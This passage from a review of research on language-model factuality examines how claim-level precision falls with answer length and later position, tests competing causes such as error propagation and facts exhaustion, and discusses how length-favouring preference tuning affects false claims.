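The larger sample, which Min and colleagues scored by software, also shows little relationship between the number of claims and precision. GPT-4 averaged 60.8 claims per biography and ChatGPT 37.0, at comparable precision, and GPT-4 declined slightly fewer requests. Two small open models, MPT Chat and StableLM, averaged 37.3 and 38.0 claims, about as many as ChatGPT, but their precision was only about 30% and 17%. Among the three sizes of Alpaca, precision rose with model size, although the number of claims hardly changed.

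This is consistent with the experiment on GPT-4o. GPT-4 may have learned enough facts to make 61 claims about as reliably as ChatGPT makes 37, and ChatGPT's precision might well have fallen if users had asked it for 61. Models differ enough in knowledge, search and how often they decline to answer to hide a length effect of a few points.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, show how misleading length can be as an explanation. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, compared two of them with similar models that don't reason in this way. They used VeriScore's counts of claims on six sets of questions, one of which was the 183 biographies. The figures are averages over the six sets:

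| Model | Type | Precision | Detail level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Standard | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B | Reasoning | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Standard | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 44.7% | 27.0 |

QwQ gave more supported claims than Qwen 2.5, but its precision was 13 points lower. This looks like the usual tradeoff between detail and precision. DeepSeek-R1, however, had both lower precision and fewer supported claims than DeepSeek-V3.

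Dividing the detail level by precision gives a rough estimate of the total number of claims. The estimate tends to be too high because both figures are averages. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose counts Chen and colleagues report directly, it gives 52 claims, but the true average was about 46. On the biographies, the estimate is about 60 claims for both DeepSeek models, but V3 had 24.0 supported claims and R1 only 19.0, so R1 was less accurate at about the same length. Chen and colleagues suspect that the training of reasoning models concentrates on mathematics and coding and neglects factual accuracy.

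QwQ wrote more than Qwen 2.5, but how many more supported claims it made depended on the questions. On LongFact, Qwen 2.5 made an estimated 46 claims and QwQ made 75, with 9 more supported claims from QwQ. On biographies, Qwen 2.5 made an estimated 38 claims and QwQ made 69, but QwQ had only 0.6 more supported claims. On a set of especially hard questions, QwQ made about 24 more claims and had slightly fewer supported ones. These figures are not marginal precisions because they compare different models, but they show that the number of supported claims can stay almost the same while the total nearly doubles. A GPT-4o judge nevertheless preferred QwQ's answers to Qwen 2.5's in 68% of comparisons across the six sets.

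### When a short answer is less accurate

Everyone in the biography experiment exists and has a Wikipedia page, so each request had a correct answer. Other questions rest on a false assumption, and an accurate reply has to reject the question. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on such questions in *Phare*, a set of safety tests from the AI testing company Giskard.

For this part of Phare, Le Jeune and colleagues generated questions in English, French and Spanish from satirical websites such as *The Onion* and *Le Gorafi*, and asked the models these questions seriously. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. No country had such a plan, and a model passes if it rejects the story or says it knows of no such event. Other questions are reasonable and only the satirical answer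 is absurd, such as a question about the second most common cause of death in the United States, where the satirical answer is yoga. For these, a model passes if it gives any other answer, even a wrong one. Three language models judge each reply, and the majority decides.

Of the 876 prompts for each model, 446 included an instruction to be brief, such as to answer "in a few words". The other 430 had a neutral instruction or none. The instructions to be brief made a statistically significant difference to the performance of 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. In the worst case, performance dropped by 20%. The other six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant effect.

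*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's own account of the results, suggests that correcting a false assumption takes more words than accepting it. A model can answer the question about the elite units with a single made-up answer, "Italy". A useful correction has to tell the reader that there is no such plan, explain where the story comes from, and perhaps describe the real situation. A model limited to a few words must choose between a short invention and a refusal that may look unhelpful.

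This is plausible, but Phare does not test it. "There is no such plan" is five words, so a lack of room cannot be the whole explanation. A request for an answer in a few words may also imply that a short answer exists. None of the brief instructions gave the models permission to reject the question. Adding that permission would be a simple way to separate the two explanations, because it would change what counts as an acceptable reply without allowing more words.

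A longer answer does not guarantee a correction either. For the question about the elite units, Le Jeune and colleagues print a quite long misleading answer that names the Italian Carabinieri, a secret agreement called the "Colère" plan, and the two leaders who supposedly made it. This answer contains several false claims, so by that measure it is worse than the single word "Italy", which contains one.

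GPT-4o was therefore more precise in short answers about real people and less reliable in short answers to questions from satire. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of supported claims in texts of at least 100 words, whereas Phare gives each answer a single verdict and reports neither claim counts nor answer lengths. An answer of a few words is also much shorter than any text in the biography experiment. Dora's broader conclusion that conciseness harms factual reliability goes beyond this evidence, because the statistical tests that Le Jeune and colleagues report for brief instructions cover only the questions from satire. For questions with a sound premise, the better evidence is that shorter answers are more precise.

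### Evidence on newer models

Zhao and colleagues used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements of claim-level precision at several requested lengths for a 2026 model, so it is unknown whether the decline is now smaller or begins only in much longer answers.

More recent figures for claim-level errors come from tests that did not set a length for the answers. Chen and colleagues cite a precision of about 40% for leading models in 2025 on Factory, a set of questions that its creators selected for difficulty. This is weak evidence about precision on everyday questions, and the result depends on the evaluator as much here as elsewhere. VeriScore gave DeepSeek-V3 a precision of 39.8% on the same 183 biographies for which BAFE gave GPT-4o over 90%, a gap much too large to attribute to the models alone.

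Some evidence suggests that newer models are not much better at resisting false information. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with models from the same companies that were about 18 months older, and found little or no improvement in Phare's hallucination tests. Reasoning models were better at refuting false claims that a user stated openly, but no better at noticing a false assumption inside a question. In the earlier tests, models did worse on this second kind of question when told to be brief. Berenstein does not report a new comparison of brief and neutral instructions, so it is unknown whether asking for brevity still has this effect.

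The results for the two sets of subjects in the GPT-4o experiment allow a guess about claim-level precision. If the error rate still rises by a factor of about 1.7 between 100 and 500 words, a model that gets 1% of claims wrong in 100-word biographies would get about 1.7% wrong in 500-word ones. This 0.7-point fall in precision would be hard to detect with an evaluator that disagrees with people on 11% of claims. The longer biography would still contain 8.6 times as many errors, but at one claim for every four words, this would mean a rise from 0.25 errors to about 2.

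## Why claims later in an answer are less accurate

Min and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by three language model systems. Precision was lower towards the end of the biographies than at the beginning for all three systems, even PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. Min and colleagues suggested two likely reasons but did not test them. Biographies tend to begin with facts such as nationality and profession, which appear more often in a model's training data than the details that follow. One false claim may also lead the model to make others.

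The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If models run short of well-known facts, they should stop earlier or get more information. If early errors cause later ones, correcting the first error before the model builds on it would help more.

### Precision by position

Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, used the same human labels and grouped each biography's sentences into fifths by position. Unsupported claims made up a larger share of ChatGPT's later sentences. Tu and colleagues then used FActScore's software to check a sample of 100 biographies from each of six other models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. Precision was again highest at the beginning, although it changed very little for Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large.

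The number of unsupported claims still rose considerably for those two. If the share of claims that are unsupported stays the same while their number rises, the later fifths must contain more claims. This may be partly due to the grouping, because an eight-sentence answer has one sentence in the first fifth and two in the last. To judge whether a model becomes less accurate, the share is therefore more useful than the number.

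Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, measured how cleanly a biography divides into a mostly true beginning and a mostly false remainder. For a text with N claims, their semantic drift score is

score = the maximum over k of ½ × (share of the first k claims that are supported + share of the other N − k claims that are unsupported)

The drift point is the k with the highest value. The score is 1 if every true claim comes before every false one. Llama 2 70B averaged 0.78 on 500 biographies. Six other models, including GPT-4, averaged between 0.77 and 0.79.

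Spataru and colleagues expect a text with no such order to score around 0.5. This is too low, because the formula picks the best of many possible splits, and one of them will usually score well by chance. Their comparison with randomly reordered claims is more informative. In over 40% of Llama's biographies, the true claims came first to a degree that chance would rarely produce. In 37% of the biographies, the drift point was in the first tenth of the claims, and fewer than 7% began with ten true claims.

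### What models know about their later claims

Tu and colleagues also tested whether models have less knowledge about what they write later. They turned each claim into a question with a proposed answer, and asked the model that had written the claim whether the answer was true, false or "none of the above". The Self-Known score, K, is the share of supported claims that the model accepts, and the Self-Unknown score, U, is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

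When "none of the above" was available as a third option, ChatGPT stopped accepting many supported claims, and it did so more often for claims from later in the biography. Almost none of its verdicts on unsupported claims changed. ChatGPT therefore seems to have been less sure of its later claims even when they were true, which fits the idea that well-known facts come first.

Tu and colleagues connect these scores to precision with a formula. If p is the precision, the model accepts a share K × p + (1 − U) × (1 − p) of all its claims. Assuming that this equals the share that is actually supported, p, gives

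p = (1 − U) / (2 − U − K)

The formula describes a model that accepts as many claims as are true, though not necessarily the same ones. It is odd as a causal explanation, because it gives a precision of zero for a model that recognises all of its false claims (U = 1) but doubts some true ones. For ChatGPT, the formula's results closely matched the human figures at each position. The share of claims ChatGPT would accept therefore fell along with the share that were true, which is further evidence that its knowledge of the later claims was weaker.

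For the newer models, K and U changed little from the beginning of an answer to the end. Tu and colleagues infer from this that error propagation must also contribute to the later errors. That does not follow, because K and U are rates within the supported and unsupported claims, and can stay the same while the mix of the two changes for any reason. The scores are also a poor measure of knowledge, since even the strongest models accepted only around half of their own supported claims.

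### Error propagation

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate three possible causes in experiments on biographies written by GPT-4o. The first was error propagation. The second, "long context", was that models lose accuracy simply because they have more preceding text to take into account. The third, facts exhaustion, was that a model states what it knows best first and must then use less certain material.

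For error propagation, they began by checking whether errors cluster. They wrote each biography as a series of zeros for supported claims and ones for unsupported claims. If x_t is the value for claim t, x̄ is the average and N is the number of claims, the correlation between claims k places apart is

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

where the upper sum runs from t = 1 to N − k and the lower one from 1 to N. The average correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims two to eight places apart.

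A correlation of 0.1 is larger than it sounds when errors are rare. If 9.5% of claims are wrong, as in the 500-word biographies, then about 19% of the claims right after an error are wrong, compared with 9% of those right after a supported claim. But an effect that lasts for only one claim can't explain a decline over hundreds of words. If the first claim has an 8.6% chance of being wrong, and each error adds 10 percentage points to the next claim's chance, the chance rises to about 9.5% for the second claim and hardly changes after that.

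Some of this correlation may come from how answers are split into claims rather than from propagation. When a splitter turns one mistake into several overlapping claims, as with Michael Collins's post on Apollo 11, that mistake counts as several neighbouring errors. However, the average could also miss occasional propagation over longer distances. A wrong birth year in the first sentence might cause a wrong age at death in the last, but such pairs are too few to affect a correlation over all claims.

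In the second test, Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of each biography less accurate and had GPT-4o continue from either the original or the altered sentence. In their example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

| Precision | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original first sentence | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
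| Altered first sentence | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

After an altered first sentence, the second sentence was only 0.5 points less precise, and the text after the first sentence as a whole was slightly more precise, though that increase could easily be due to chance. Each biography has about 60 claims after the first sentence, which gives around 11,000 claims per condition, so a fall of 2 points would probably have been visible.

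In the top row, GPT-4o's precision drops 5 points between the first sentence and the second, and little more than 1 point after that. This agrees with the earlier estimate that the text after the first hundred words is about equally reliable throughout.

The main weakness of this experiment is that it typically changed only a detail. About 83% of the claims in the altered first sentence were still supported, and GPT-4o can write about Ford's films without using his date of birth. A stronger test would alter something that later claims depend on, for example by introducing Ford as a British painter, and count only later claims that don't just repeat the planted error.

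Human labels from 2023 suggest that claims that depend on an earlier error are fairly common in weaker models. Min and colleagues labeled these claims "irrelevant", along with off-subject claims, which were rare for ChatGPT. Nearly 10% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies were irrelevant, so most of these must have depended on an earlier error. Irrelevant claims account for up to 23% of the claims that counted against ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that earlier errors caused later ones, because ChatGPT might have made a different mistake in the same place if the earlier claim had been right.

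### When early errors do cause later ones

It is much easier to show that early errors cause later ones when a model has to justify an answer it has already given. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The sets asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", and that answer was wrong on 60% of the questions for ChatGPT and 83% for GPT-4.

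The models then gave false details to support their wrong answers. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When Zhang and colleagues asked it in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false justifications when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models therefore probably made most of these false claims because they had already given a wrong answer.

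Zhang and colleagues expect this "snowballing" when the model states its answer before its reasons and the question needs more steps of reasoning than the model can carry out before its first word. Asking for step-by-step reasoning makes the model give its reasons first. This eliminated the errors on the senator questions and reduced them to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But when GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time.

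Biographies rarely meet these conditions. A prime number has no factors except 1 and itself, so once a model has said that a prime number isn't prime, any other factors it gives must be wrong. No such rule connects an actor's date of birth to his films. Zhang and colleagues suspected that snowballing also affects open-ended writing, but the results from altering first sentences provide little support for this, at least for errors in details.

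In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 wrong answers that three models had given to questions about obscure facts, replaced the first wrong fact in each, and let the model write the rest again. Putting in the correct fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, but putting in a different wrong fact reduced it about as much (p = 0.38). If later errors had occurred because the first claim was false, another false claim should have caused them too. The result therefore weakens the case for propagation, but doesn't rule it out, because the sample is small enough to hide a moderate difference between the two replacements.

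When Sadi and colleagues asked for the fact by itself, the models answered only 2 of the 111 items correctly. GPT-4's 87% is not directly comparable, because rejecting a false claim is easier than producing the right one. Still, the large difference suggests that first errors about obscure facts come mainly from missing knowledge.

Research agents, which search and read over many steps before writing a report, may be more like the prime-number questions. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a "domino effect" in which later claims and actions build on earlier false ones. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, over 57% of the errors that started such chains occurred in the early stage. The links show that later errors follow from or rely on earlier ones, but nobody corrected an earlier error to see whether the later one would disappear. An early error is also followed by more steps,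 so there are more places for a link to appear. Even so, propagation is more plausible here than in a biography, because an agent uses what it has already found to decide what to look for next.

### Long context

To test the long-context hypothesis, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies in two sections. The first section covered the person's early or personal life and ranged from about 100 to 500 words. The second covered their career and was always about 200 words. Only the second section was scored.

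The later section's precision hardly changed as the section before it got longer. When the preceding section covered early life and grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision went from 92.50% to 92.26%. When it covered personal life and grew from about 150 to 450 words, precision went from 92.49% to 92.79%. The amount of text before a claim therefore seems to make little difference at these lengths.

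This is also evidence about error propagation. A longer first section contains more errors, and in a related experiment sections of this kind were only about 82% to 86% accurate at 400 words. If errors generally made GPT-4o less accurate from then on, the career section should have become less accurate. The result does not rule out propagation within a single topic, since a false claim about someone's childhood may have no bearing on their career.

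The range of lengths is a bigger limitation, because a few hundred words is very little text for a current model. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that faithfulness fell towards the end of much longer answers. They asked four models to summarise documents of roughly 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in up to 30% of the original length. A program then compared the claims in each summary with the document and scored each fifth of the summary for faithfulness, from 0 to 1. For the longest documents, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Only Mistral 7B's scores stayed about level or rose slightly.

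The usual explanation, that the model lacks knowledge, doesn't account for this decline, because the model had the document. A summary could still run out of important material that is easy to state accurately. Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries of news articles with summaries written by people. The human summaries' scores dipped in the middle but recovered towards the end, so the decline is not inevitable in summaries.

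Yang and colleagues suggest, as their preferred explanation, that models rely too much on their own text and too little on the document as they continue. Their evidence comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier part of the text influences the next word. Llama's attention to the last sentence of its summary was nearly four times its attention to the first or middle sentence, while Mistral's was about even. The explanation is plausible, but a contrast between two models doesn't establish it, since Llama and Mistral differ in many other ways.

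### Facts exhaustion

Zhao and colleagues tested facts exhaustion by changing the amount of text on each topic in each answer while keeping the total length at 800 words. In the single-topic condition, GPT-4o wrote one answer of 400 words on a person's early life and another of 400 words on the person's career. In the multiple-topic condition, it wrote two answers that each had 200 words on early life and 200 on career, in opposite orders. Only the single-topic condition required GPT-4o to find 400 words of material on one topic for a single answer.

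The multiple-topic answers were more precise for all three pairs of topics, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. Precision was 88.27% compared with 86.02% for early life and career, and 85.35% compared with 82.49% for early life and personal life.

The drop is larger for the additional text alone. Suppose a 400-word section consists of the 200-word section plus 200 more words with the same number of claims. The precision of the added words is then 2 × 86.02 − 88.27 = 83.8% for early life and career, and 79.6% for early life and personal life. The added text is 4.5 and 5.7 points less precise than the text before it.

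The experiment shows quite clearly that GPT-4o becomes less accurate as it writes more about the same topic, but it is weaker evidence about why. If errors propagate only within a topic, changing topic after 200 words would stop them and produce the same result. The only direct evidence against this explanation is the test with altered first sentences, where the alterations were mostly to details. BAFE may also contribute to the difference if it wrongly rejects more claims late in a section.

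Facts exhaustion is nevertheless the more natural explanation, because it fits other findings that propagation does not predict. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from about 80% for people who appear very often in the training data to 16% for the rarest. A model with few facts about someone should run out of them sooner. Jafari and colleagues found that models tend to cover the most important facts first, which also fits, since those facts are usually the most repeated.

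GPT-4o's other scores support the same conclusion. Its 400-word biographies with two assigned topics had a precision of 88% or less, compared with 90.5% for ordinary 500-word biographies, probably because GPT-4o had to write 200 words on someone's early life even if it knew almost nothing about it. If the career sections were about 92.5% accurate, as in the long-context experiment, the early-life sections must have been only about 84% accurate. The choice of topic therefore made a bigger difference than several hundred words of length.

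These experiments were limited to one model, one kind of text and answers of no more than about 700 words. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred exhaustion from GPT-4o's output and could not examine its knowledge directly. "Exhaustion" here means that the model can state the remaining facts less reliably, since it does not cross facts off a list as it writes. ChatGPT was less confident in true claims that came later in its answers, which is perhaps the closest thing to direct evidence for this, though it comes from an older model.

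Exhaustion also can't explain every late error. In the earlier test where models had to list requested facts, accuracy fell with each later position. The models could not start with the facts they knew best and finish with the others, because the query determined what they had to include. Keeping track of several requests may be a separate problem.

### Late errors in descriptions of images

Models that describe images are a useful comparison because researchers can change how much there is to describe. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested three such models on 500 photographs. As with errors in biographies, mentions of objects that were not in the picture became more frequent later in the text.

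Zheng and colleagues then either cropped each photograph to about a third of its area or added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked the model for other details. Each change made the invented objects appear earlier in the answer. Adding more sentences of description moved them earlier still.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the cause is "context" and not length. They use "context" to include the image and everything the text has already mentioned, which differs from how Zhao and colleagues use the word when they find that long context doesn't matter. Part of Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that a model tries to give a complete description, and invents objects when it has too few recognised ones left. This is very close to facts exhaustion.

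The cropped photographs are the better evidence for exhaustion. Adding description to the prompt leaves the model with fewer new things to mention, but it also makes the context longer. Cropping removes material without adding text, and it has the same effect. A similar experiment for text would give a model 10, 20 or 40 facts about an invented person, ask for biographies of the same length, and record where the false claims begin. If the exhaustion explanation is right, they should begin later when the model has more facts.

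Zheng and colleagues propose a second mechanism. The model has to stay consistent with what it has written but avoid repeating it, which may spread its attention over the image without focusing it on any object. As evidence, they found that within a description, the attention patterns for invented objects resembled each other more than those for real objects did. As with the summaries, these patterns accompany the errors but may not cause them.

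### What each cause implies for the remedy

If facts exhaustion is the main cause, the simplest remedy is to stop earlier. Spataru and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 70B, whose full biographies averaged 44 claims with a precision of 44.6%. One method compared each new sentence with alternative versions of the biography and stopped the text when the sentence disagreed with them too much. At its most permissive setting, this method reduced the average to 18 claims and raised precision to 64.8%, but it kept only 58% of the supported claims. On average, it removed about 18 false claims and 8 true ones per biography.

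Stopping at the drift point would have raised precision to 81.7%, with about ten claims left. This is only a benchmark, because finding the drift point requires knowing which claims are true. (Removing individual uncertain claims, the subject of a later section, could in principle keep the true ones that come after it.)

Broadening the topic should also help, as in Zhao and colleagues' gain of 2 to 3 points, but only if the model has reliable material on the new topics. Replacing the second half of a 400-word section on someone's career with 200 words on their early life could easily make the text less accurate. When a user does not need a particular topic, it is probably better to let the model choose one.

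If models make more errors later in an answer because they run out of facts, giving them more facts through retrieval should reduce errors overall and delay the decline in accuracy. Tu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro relevant Wikipedia passages and found far fewer unsupported claims, although the number still rose towards the end of answers. They attribute this rise to error propagation but did not test that explanation. The models may also have used up the useful facts in the passages, or they may have relied on the passages less as they wrote, as Yang and colleagues suggest for summaries.

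If long context is the problem, dividing the work into shorter pieces should help. Yang and colleagues tried this by having Llama summarise each part of a document separately and then merge the results. The faithfulness score for the last fifth of the summary rose from 0.64 to 0.75, and the gap between it and the average of the first four fifths shrank from about 0.10 to 0.02. Merging separate summaries also gives the model fresh material for each part, so the improvement doesn't prove that attention was the cause.

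Correcting early errors should improve later claims only if the later claims depend on those errors. Spataru and colleagues tried to restore Llama's accuracy by having it call a question-answering program while it wrote. With one call per biography, precision was 43.9%, slightly below the original 44.6%. Unlimited calls raised it to 54.4%, but the biographies averaged only 19 claims, and stopping early gave higher precision at about that length. In biographies, a correction is therefore worth making mainly because it fixes that one error. In a calculation or a long research task, where one wrong result can determine the next ten steps, checking early results before continuing is likely to prevent many more errors.

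## What preference tuning that rewards length does to factual errors

Preference tuning could lower factual precision in four steps. Raters prefer longer answers, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, the tuned model writes more, and the additional text is less accurate than the rest. Researchers have measured the first three steps directly, though mostly with models from 2023. The fourth is partly an inference. GPT-4o's biographies became less precise when Zhao and colleagues asked for more words, but training a model to write more may also change its answers in other ways. In the studies that checked facts before and after tuning, length was not the only thing that changed.

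### From preferences to longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the first three steps in three sets of preference data in *A Long Way to Go*. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them from a prompt that made it worse. For each set, they trained a reward model and used it to tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama model already fine-tuned on example answers.

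| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before tuning, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after tuning, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the untuned model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
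| Win rate over the untuned model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The preference data favor length only weakly, with the longer answer preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs. The reward models' scores follow length much more closely, even among eight answers to the same question. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that the pairs they learned easily were mostly those in which the longer answer was preferred. When a reward model confidently scored the wrong answer higher, that answer was usually the longer one.

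To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared the average reward before and after tuning within each group. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups, which gives the 2% in the table. This figure is rough because few tuned answers were as short as the original ones. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the within-group share was 15%. On Stack, the original answers were already close to the maximum length, so tuning had less room to lengthen them.

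They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Tuning on this formula reproduced nearly all of the improvement in win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The judges were language models that simulate human raters, and they may favour length themselves. However, that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the untuned model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%, while the model tuned on length won 56% with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model prevented repetitive text, so the model had to become more descriptive to gain length. Nobody checked whether the new descriptions were true.

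Tuning does not always lengthen answers. When the Stack data was balanced so that longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often, the tuned model's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to the standard tuned model's in 57% of comparisons. The same method failed on RLCD, where the correlation between reward and length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, and on WebGPT, where the balanced reward model was little better than guessing.

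### Newer reward models and judges

Some newer reward models are biased toward shorter answers instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models on school mathematics questions, using a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. An older model based on DeBERTa did so much more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did so less often when it was padded, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

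Fein and colleagues also compared 64 answers to each of a set of general prompts. The absolute correlation between reward and length averaged 0.10 across the five reward models. This is far below the 0.55 to 0.72 reported in 2023, though the prompts and answers were different. Companies may use other reward models for their own chatbots, so the result doesn't show that the bias has disappeared from commercial training.

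The evidence on whether model judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a standard set of conversations. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Values this close to zero are surprising, because even an unbiased judge would show some correlation if the better answers in the set tended to be longer. Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions for the judges and caution that the result may not hold for others. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a preference for longer answers in most of its five judges and for concise ones in Claude Sonnet 4.

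Preference tuning in 2023 was well documented to reward longer answers, but it's no longer safe to assume that a given reward model does.

### False claims before and after tuning

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, provide the most useful evidence on whether tuning adds false claims. They first trained Llama 2 70B to imitate human-written answers to 3,200 instructions, a method called supervised tuning. The tuned model then scored several of its own answers to each prompt, and they used the best and worst for preference tuning, which adjusts the model directly on such pairs. No human raters took part in this second stage, so the experiment does not test whether human preferences cause errors.

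The table shows results for biographies of the same 183 people as in earlier sections, scored using FActScore without its penalty for short answers.

| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, shown five examples | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After supervised tuning | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After supervised and preference tuning | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
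| Llama 2 Chat, tuned by Meta | 33.2% | 23.4 | 43.6 |

Preference tuning added 3.5 supported claims and 8.2 unsupported ones per biography, so only about 30% of the net increase was supported. A GPT-4 judge still preferred the tuned model to its predecessor in 73% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions. Supervised tuning, which came first, had already lowered precision by 8.4 points, and preference tuning lowered it by only 2.4 more.

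Lin and colleagues argue that the scoring favours long, detailed answers because one number has to represent every quality of an answer, and accuracy gets too little weight. They infer this from the tuned model's output, which was 22% longer on biographies and 64% longer on AlpacaEval. They don't report how closely the scores followed length.

Length alone could explain the fall in precision on biographies. Llama's answers grew from 48 to 60 claims, and its error rate rose by about 4% in relative terms. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the same growth in length would have raised GPT-4o's error rate by about 6% in relative terms. The two models are very different, so this comparison doesn't rule out other causes.

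The other two sets of questions fit this explanation less well:

| | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in length | +22% | +64% | +69% |
| Precision before preference tuning | 44.7% | 38.6% | 54.4% |
| Precision after preference tuning | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Added supported claims per answer | 3.5 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Added unsupported claims per answer | 8.2 | 5.6 | 1.0 |

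Alpaca Fact contains the 241 AlpacaEval instructions that call for factual answers, and FAVA contains 141 instructions that require knowledge. Answers to both grew much more than the biographies did, but precision rose on Alpaca Fact. On FAVA, average precision could fall even though seven of every eight added claims were supported, because FActScore gives every answer equal weight. If we pool all the claims instead, the supported share on FAVA rises from 45% to 51%.

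This experiment shows a clear drop in precision only for biographies. One likely reason is facts exhaustion. A biography has to stay with a single person, so the model can run out of facts it has learned, while broader questions probably leave more room to add them. Lin and colleagues give the example of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, for whom the preference-tuned model wrote a detailed biography with many errors. Its biography of the better-known actor Ji Sung was also detailed but mostly correct.

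### Training on unfamiliar facts

Tuning that doesn't reward length can also increase errors, by training the model on facts it doesn't know. Lin and colleagues tested this in a pilot study with Llama 2 7B, which they trained on biographies of 500 people and tested on the usual 183. Biographies that the model wrote with the help of retrieved documents had a precision of 55.4%, compared with 39.1% for those it wrote without them.

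| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Supervised, on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised, on retrieval-assisted biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference, its own more accurate biographies over its less accurate ones | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preference, retrieval-assisted biographies over its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

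Training on the more accurate text made the model less accurate, by a small amount in supervised tuning and a very large amount in preference tuning, where precision fell to 23.5%. The model seems to have learned to write the kind of detail that a model can find in documents, but it had no documents when tested. A preference for more claims is unlikely to be the cause. The tuned model made about 48 claims, but the preferred texts were probably no more detailed than the rejected ones, since on the test subjects the retrieval-assisted biographies averaged about 34 claims and the model's own about 36.

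Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how this could happen. When a training example depends on a fact the model lacks, the model can't easily learn the connection between the question and the answer. It can still reduce its training loss, the measure of error that training minimises, by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions generally look like:

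P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, s_i), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here s_i is the training target for example i, such as the correct answer, and L is the loss. P_unf is the best guess that can be made without using the question. If the unfamiliar examples all have confident, specific answers, this guess will also be confident and specific, and it will usually be false.

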